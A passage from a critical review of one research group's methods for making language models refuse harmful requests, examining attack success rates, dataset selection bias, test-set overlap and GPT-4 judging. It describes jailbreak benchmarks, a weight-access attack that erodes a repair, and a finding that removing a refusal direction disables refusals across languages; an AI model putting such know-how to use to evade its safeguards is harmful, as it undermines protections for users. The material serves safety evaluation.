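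Banerjee and colleagues also built an all-language version, which needs only one set of repaired weights. It uses heads that rank highly in at least 75% of the languages. The attack success rates below are its MultiJail results averaged within each group.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 41.6% → 19.0% | 43.5% → 24.8% | 38.7% → 23.3% |
| Qwen 2 | 22.8% → 11.2% | 21.5% → 11.5% | 30.3% → 24.3% |
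| Mistral v0.3 | 29.6% → 16.0% | 29.3% → 22.8% | 11.7% → 2.7% |
| Phi 3.5 | 20.4% → 4.4% | 24.0% → 18.0% | 21.7% → 19.3% |

The contrast is sharpest for Phi 3.5, a small Microsoft model, whose rate fell by almost four-fifths in the high-resource languages but hardly changed in the low-resource ones. Mistral is the exception, with its largest relative improvement in the low-resource group. But its rate there was already low, perhaps because it often can't write a usable answer in those languages, harmful or not.

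The paper's text describes worse results for the language-by-language version on MultiJail than its table shows. According to the text, the original rates in low-resource languages are often above 60% and the final rates are rarely below 40%. In the table, however, no untreated model exceeds 52% in any of these languages. Low-resource languages remain a problem in both accounts, but how large a problem is unclear.

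On XThreatBench, the group's own multilingual set, the all-language version made Phi 3.5 less safe in five of the twelve languages: Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian, Bengali and Telugu. In Thai, the unsafe rate rose from 5% to 16%, or from about 13 to 40 of 250 questions, which is too large an increase to dismiss as noise. But Banerjee and colleagues write that this version consistently improves on the original models. Anyone using it would need to test every language they plan to support.

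General ability was almost unaffected. In the language-by-language version, no model lost more than 0.1 points on MMLU. Safety Arithmetic caused larger losses on Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, which would be expected because it changes far more weights, although the two papers tested different models.

### SafeMath

*SafeMath* (Basu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) deals with arithmetic problems whose stories contain violence, abuse or hatred. The arithmetic is legitimate, so refusing would be unhelpful, but a tutoring program shouldn't repeat the harmful language in its explanation. The method uses two in-context vectors to try to steer the model toward a correct solution without that language.

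They compute the safety vector much as Safety Arithmetic does. The correctness vector comes from right and wrong solutions to the same math problems. To produce the wrong solutions, they swap addition with subtraction and multiplication with division. At every layer *l* and every token, they add both vectors to the activation:

h′ = h + αMₗ + βSₗ,

where M is the correctness vector and S the safety vector. They then restore the activation's original length. SafeMath trains no model at all, not even a harmful copy.

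The tests cover five models, one of which has 70 billion parameters, ten times the size of the models in most of the group's work. The table gives the share of about 1,920 harmful word problems that each model solved correctly. The LlamaMath models here are newer than the one in *Safety Arithmetic*.

| Treatment | LlamaMath 8B | LlamaMath 70B | DeepSeekMath 7B | Qwen2Math 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
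| None | 84.90% | 84.48% | 86.93% | 78.18% | 77.66% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 86.35% | 91.82% | 87.76% | 70.89% | 49.01% |
| Safety Arithmetic's steering | 64.06% | 91.25% | 50.52% | 78.91% | 32.40% |
| SafeMath, safety vector only | 88.02% | 91.84% | 87.86% | 78.80% | 77.71% |
| SafeMath, both vectors | 89.84% | 92.34% | 88.23% | 80.83% | 79.58% |

Using both vectors gave the best accuracy on every model, but on the 70B model it beat a simple safety instruction by half a point, or about ten problems. Basu and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of α and β for each model and reported the one with the best trade-off, which tends to overstate the result if they used the test problems to choose.

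Safety Arithmetic's steering scored surprisingly poorly, given that SafeMath's safety vector uses essentially the same technique. On LlamaMath 8B, Safety Arithmetic's steering scored 64.06% and SafeMath's scored 88.02%. The difference presumably comes from the examples used to build the vector and from its strength, which Basu and colleagues tuned for each model. Steering therefore looks fragile, since a vector that works well on one model can ruin another's arithmetic. By their description, Basu and colleagues applied only the steering half of Safety Arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't test subtracting the harm vector.

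The evidence on safety is more modest than that on accuracy. Human annotators read solutions to 200 of the problems and judged 50% of LlamaMath 8B's solutions safe after treatment, up from 40.5% before. Two other models improved by 7 to 7.5 points. A method that leaves half of the solutions unsafe isn't ready for a classroom, even if "unsafe" here often means repeating a nasty story rather than giving dangerous instructions.

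### Methods that train a reward model

In *ProSocialAlign*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) argue that a flat refusal can fail someone in distress. They want answers that are safe and also empathetic, sensitive, non-judgmental, truthful and helpful. The method begins with Safety Arithmetic's subtraction of a trimmed harm vector. It then uses a second language model, a reward model, to favor tokens that fit a chosen balance of the five qualities. The probability of the next token is proportional to

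p(x) × r(x)^(1/β),

where p is the repaired model's probability, r is the reward model's, and β controls the reward model's influence. If p gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4, r gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and β is 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32. After rescaling, the token that was less likely has a probability of 73%.

Training the reward model takes about 23,500 prompts, each with two safe answers and labels showing which answer better displays each quality. The qualities can conflict, for example when the truth is unwelcome. If two qualities pull the reward model's weights in opposing directions, the method removes the opposing part of each pull before updating the weights.

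The main score multiplies the user's weight for each quality by the answer's rating on that quality and adds up the results. ProSocialAlign scored highest on all five question sets with Llama-3. With Mistral it scored highest on only two, although the paper's text describes it as the best on more. The ratings come from the same models that labeled the training data, so the score partly measures how well the reward model learned to imitate them. It also measures the manner of an answer more than its safety. The paper does report the lowest attack success rates for ProSocialAlign, but its claim to impose "hard constraints" on harmful output is too strong, because subtracting a harm vector makes harmful tokens less likely without ruling any out.

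*AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) addresses advice that is dangerous only in some situations, such as suggesting that a user answer a friend's message right away when the user is driving. The method does not change the target model's weights, activations or token probabilities. The model writes two draft answers and criticizes them, then writes up to eight new answers with that criticism in the prompt. A trained reward model rates every reasoning step for coherence and safety, and AURA returns the answer with the highest average rating.

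On the group's own set of such situations, AURA cut the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 from 42% to 21%. On CoSafe, an outside set of multi-turn attacks, the rate fell from 16% to 10%. Without AURA, a judging model rated 11% of Llama's answers at least as safe as reference answers. That share rose to 36% with two candidates and 69% with eight. Human annotators preferred AURA's answer on safety grounds in 81 of 100 comparisons. AURA requires a reward model trained on more than 131,000 labeled steps and generates about eleven pieces of text for every reply.

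In the AURA paper, Adak and colleagues, including Hazra and Banerjee, criticize earlier parameter and decoding methods for their "rigidity and context insensitivity", citing the group's own work among the examples. The criticism fits Safety Arithmetic well, since that method applies the same correction to every question. It fits SafeInfer less well, because both of SafeInfer's models read the conversation and the penalty on each token changes with it. AURA's main experiments compare it with untreated models and not with either of these methods, so they don't show how much its extra training and computation improve on the simpler methods.

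## How far can the datasets and scores be trusted?

Most of the results so far rely on another language model to judge the answers, and many also rely on questions the group wrote itself. Both practices can bias a score, and the test sets are often small.

### The released datasets

The group has released a new dataset with almost every method. The newest, *SafeTutors* (2026), covers AI tutors and counts weak teaching as a safety failure, such as leaving a misconception uncorrected. The two cultural harm datasets come from a related paper that Banerjee led.

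| Dataset | Year | Size | Subject | How the items were made | Known to be withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NicheHazardQA | 2024 | 500 questions, 388 of them in six main topics | Hate, propaganda, violence, conspiracy theories, manipulation of learners, weapons | One model wrote them; a safer model had to object to each | Harmful answers |
| TechHazardQA | 2024 | About 1,850 instructions | Seven technology topics | Suited to plain questions or programming tasks | – |
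| NoIntentEdit | 2024 | About 40 questions with answers | Harmless questions, many on sensitive topics | Collected by topic | – |
| HarmEval | 2024 | About 550 questions | 11 uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit | GPT-4 check, then a toxicity score of at least 0.7 | – |
| Cultural harm sets | 2024 | Two sets | Cultural insensitivity | Test scenarios, and preferences from annotators | – |
| XThreatBench | 2025 | 3,000 prompts in 12 languages | Ten kinds of harm | Some human checks, a GPT-4 filter and a toxicity score of at least 0.75 | – |
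| SituationAfford | 2025 | 2,550 situations, 7,506 questions | Advice that is dangerous in context | Scenes expanded from two older sets; GPT-4o labeled the reasoning steps | – |
| ToxicGSM | 2026 | About 1,920 problems | Arithmetic with harmful stories | A model rewrote school problems; another model and people checked them | Name of the rewriting model |
| SafeTutors | 2026 | 3,135 single exchanges, 2,820 longer sessions | Tutoring in math, physics and chemistry | Organized by 11 kinds of harm and 48 narrower risks | – |

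Other researchers can test their own models on the public questions. The topic labels also help because an average can hide a large change on one subject, as it would have in the group's editing study. Much of the visible reuse is by the group. Safety Arithmetic and SafeInfer both use NicheHazardQA, and Basu and colleagues took most of ToxicGSM's harm categories from SafeInfer.

Withholding the harmful answers keeps them from people who might misuse them. But Safety Arithmetic's harm vector comes from training on those answers, so another team can't rebuild the exact vector from the public data and would have to produce its own harmful answers.

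### Which questions got in

The selection rules favor questions that are easy to recognize as harmful. For NicheHazardQA, Hazra and colleagues gave each candidate question to a safety-trained model and discarded those it answered, assuming they were harmless. This removes many harmless questions, but also any harmful ones that the model failed to refuse, which are the most important to include in a safety test.

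HarmEval and XThreatBench use Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity. Such tools give high scores to insults and crude language, but a request for dangerous technical help can be polite. A cutoff of 0.7 or 0.75 therefore favors rude wording over dangerous requests that are politely worded.

HarmEval looks like an easier test than HEx-PHI, an outside set that covers the same 11 categories of prohibited use, though the two sets differ in other ways too. In the SafeInfer tests, the untreated Llama-2 gave unsafe answers to 21.63% of HarmEval and 49.09% of HEx-PHI. For Mistral, the rates were 35.09% and 59.09%.

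ToxicGSM has a different bias, because Basu and colleagues started with about 4,000 arithmetic problems and kept only those, fewer than half, that a Qwen math model could solve after the rewriting. Accuracy on this set probably overstates how well models handle such rewritten problems in general. The comparison between treated and untreated models is less affected, since both are tested on the same problems.

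Translation adds uncertainty to the Soteria results. MultiJail, an outside dataset, has human translations for only five of the 12 languages that Banerjee and colleagues tested. They used Google Translate for the other seven, including Tamil and Telugu, two of the three low-resource languages. A garbled question may get a harmless answer because the model didn't understand it.

### Testing on the questions used to build the repair

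For Safety Arithmetic, Hazra and colleagues trained the harmful copy of the model on every question in NicheHazardQA, then tested the repaired model on the same questions. They describe no held-out set. The published scores confirm the overlap, because the percentages for the six topics fit groups of 76, 55, 84, 48, 42 and 83 questions, which add up to all 388 in the dataset. Subtracting the harm vector may therefore have suppressed answers to those questions more than it made the model cautious in general.

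SafeInfer has the same problem with HarmEval. Banerjee and colleagues trained its harmful copy of the model on about 100 of the set's questions. They also built the safety vector from HarmEval, using about 100 prompts with 11 questions each. That is twice the number of questions in the set, so some must have been repeated. The test appears to have covered the whole set, including the questions used for training and for the vector, because every category score is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 questions in each of the 11 categories.

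If the overlap greatly inflated the results, each method should score best on the dataset used in building it. The table shows the drop in the rate of unsafe answers as a share of the original rate.

| Method and model | Set used to build the repair | Fall on that set | Fall on the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Arithmetic, Llama-2 | NicheHazardQA | 82% | 47–72% |
| Safety Arithmetic, Mistral | NicheHazardQA | 17% | 31–60% |
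| SafeInfer, Llama-2 | HarmEval | 95% | 76–94% |
| SafeInfer, Mistral | HarmEval | 17% | 33–67% |

Llama-2 fits that prediction, but Mistral improved least on the shared sets. The overlap is still a flaw, and the scores on those two sets deserve little weight. But both methods also work on AdvBench, DangerousQA and HEx-PHI, which were not used to build either repair.

Hazra and colleagues also rebuilt Safety Arithmetic's steering vector from a dataset other than NicheHazardQA. With the new vector, Llama-2 gave 37 unsafe answers out of 520 on AdvBench, compared with 32 with the original. The steering step evidently doesn't depend on NicheHazardQA, but they did not report a similar test for the harm vector.

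It is unclear whether Soteria's training and test data overlap. The paper doesn't name the source of the harmful training data, and its introduction describes the method as developed "using" XThreatBench. If the harmful copy of the model was trained on XThreatBench, the scores on that benchmark have the same weakness, but those on MultiJail and XSafety do not.

AURA is split into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of 8:1:1. Adak and colleagues give the sizes of these sets in chains of reasoning, but most questions have two chains and each situation has about three questions. Unless they kept all the chains for a situation in the same set, the reward model may have trained on situations that also appear in its test data.

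### GPT-4 as the judge

The papers use different definitions of an unsafe answer. Safety Arithmetic used GPT-4 to judge whether a response was harmful. SafeInfer and Soteria used the broader test of whether the text raised ethical concerns. An answer can raise an ethical concern without giving any practical help to someone planning harm.

SafeInfer has the most thorough check of the judge, GPT-4. Four people with experience in AI safety reviewed a random 40% of the answers, and GPT-4's ratings matched theirs more than 93% of the time. The reviewers also agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.94 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

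GPT-4's agreement with people is good evidence for the large effects, because a judge that errs on 7% of answers can't by itself turn a small improvement into a fall from 49% to 4%. It is much weaker evidence for the very low rates of unsafe answers after a fix. If only 3 of 100 answers are unsafe, a judge that called everything safe would agree with people 97% of the time, so overall agreement doesn't show how many unsafe answers GPT-4 missed.

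Soteria extends the method to 12 languages with GPT-4o as the judge. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that GPT-4o is reliable and describe no new human check in those languages. They exclude any answer that GPT-4o's content filter blocked from assessment. These exclusions could make a model look safer if the filter removes the most harmful answers, or less safe if it reacts to the question and removes refusals. The paper doesn't give the number of excluded answers.

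In AURA, GPT-4o both labeled the reward model's training data and scored the final answers, so the reward model could have learned GPT-4o's particular preferences. Human checks reduce this concern. In blind comparisons from each test set, annotators chose AURA's answer as safer 82% of the time. The dataset's labels are less certain, since annotators judged only 86% of a sample of its supposedly harmful questions to be harmful.

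### Small samples and shifting baselines

With SafeInfer, the model gave unsafe answers to six of 200 DangerousQA questions, a rate of 3%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, is about 1.4% to 6.4%. The original model's rate was 12.5%, with an interval of about 8.6% to 17.8%, so the improvement is clear. SafeDecoding's rate was 5%, with an interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%. Both methods help, but their intervals overlap too much to tell from this test which is better.

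With SafeInfer, Llama-2 gave no unsafe answers on four question sets after one edit, but zero out of 200 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of almost 2%. That estimate holds only if the judge made no mistakes and the questions represent the dangers a developer cares about.

The human evaluation of SafeMath is less conclusive than Basu and colleagues suggest. LlamaMath 8B improved by 9.5 percentage points, but the interval for that gain runs from about zero to 19 points if the 200 solutions from before and the 200 from after are treated as independent samples. They call the gain substantial because the annotators agreed closely, but that agreement doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing only 200 problems. Comparing the answers problem by problem could give a narrower interval.

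The two 2024 method papers report different HEx-PHI rates for the unmodified Llama-2, 42.42% and 49.09%. This gap may also be due to chance, because the second rate comes from about 200 questions and has a confidence interval of roughly 42% to 56%, which just includes the first. The papers' different instructions to GPT-4 may also have contributed.

On NicheHazardQA, by contrast, the two papers' scores for the original Llama-2 match to two decimal places in all six topics. Separate runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so Banerjee and colleagues probably reused the earlier results. If they did, GPT-4 may have judged the original and repaired models under different instructions.

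The scores for rival methods are harder to explain. Both papers tested SafeDecoding and Self-CD on Llama-2, with these attack success rates.

| Question set | SafeDecoding in *Safety Arithmetic* | SafeDecoding in *SafeInfer* | Self-CD in *Safety Arithmetic* | Self-CD in *SafeInfer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 8.21% | 4.92% | 9.56% | 3.30% |
| DangerousQA | 5.08% | 5.00% | 7.13% | 5.50% |
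| NicheHazardQA | 7.33% | 2.77% | 7.98% | 8.79% |
| HEx-PHI | 19.80% | 6.36% | 22.78% | 4.20% |

Self-CD's HEx-PHI rate is more than five times as high in one paper as in the other, a difference far too large to be sampling error. Safety Arithmetic's rate of 11.82% is much better than the higher figure but clearly worse than the lower one. Its advantage over existing methods therefore depends on how the researchers set up those methods, and the published scores aren't enough to determine which of the group's own methods is best.

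### Harder tests and outside evidence

Most of the headline scores come from harmful questions asked plainly, and the repairs are weaker against deliberate attacks. On HarmBench, an outside dataset, Llama-2 with Safety Arithmetic gave unsafe answers to 8.18% of plain requests. A published attack that requires access to the model's weights removed most of the repair's advantage, raising the rate to 19.49%, compared with 26.41% for the unrepaired model under the same attack.

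Soteria held up better in relative terms. Two published attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded 53% and 49% of the time in MultiJail's high-resource languages, and Soteria reduced these rates to 33% and 29%. Hazra is a co-author of the first attack. The paper describes no attack designed to get around Soteria, so such an attack might succeed more often.

Steering also gives mixed results on new models. In *Safety Arithmetic*, the full method lowered two math models' accuracy on ordinary school problems by only about one percentage point, but in the SafeMath tests, the steering half alone sharply reduced accuracy on three of the five models. Two researchers worked on both papers, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the drop.

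Another reason for caution is that neither *Safety Arithmetic* nor *SafeInfer* includes a plain safety instruction among its main comparisons. *AxBench* (2025), an outside study by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways to make two Gemma models express chosen concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that altered activations, and fine-tuning came second. The test covered general concepts, so it doesn't show that prompting is the best way to obtain refusals, but it does show that a written instruction is a strong alternative. *SafeMath* does include a safety instruction in its comparisons, and the instruction gave better accuracy than Safety Arithmetic's steering on four of five models.

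Steering may work better during training than after it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied vectors for traits such as malice and sycophancy. Steering a fine-tuned model away from a bad trait reduced the trait but could also lower the model's general ability. They also tried adding the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, fine-tuning shifted the weights less towards it, and the model kept more of its ability. This helps developers who control the fine-tuning, but not someone who has downloaded a finished model, which is the case Hazra and colleagues designed their repairs for.

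The evidence on subtracting a harm vector is also mixed. The closest outside test is still Zhou and colleagues' test of RESTA, which did well on Qwen2.5 but poorly on Llama-3.1. Their filtered vector and the newer task vectors by Perin and colleagues support the idea of repairing weights by subtraction, but suggest that the unfiltered vector in Safety Arithmetic is no longer the best choice.

For Soteria, the main question is whether each language needs its own correction. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless requests into 14 languages and located the direction in the activations that controls refusal. They found considerable overlap between languages. Removing the English direction also disabled refusals almost completely in the other languages.

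That finding favors Soteria's all-language version. But a shared refusal mechanism doesn't guarantee equal safety, because a model may still fail to detect a harmful request in a language it handles poorly. This could explain Soteria's weaker results in low-resource languages, although the machine-translated questions make the cause especially hard to identify there.
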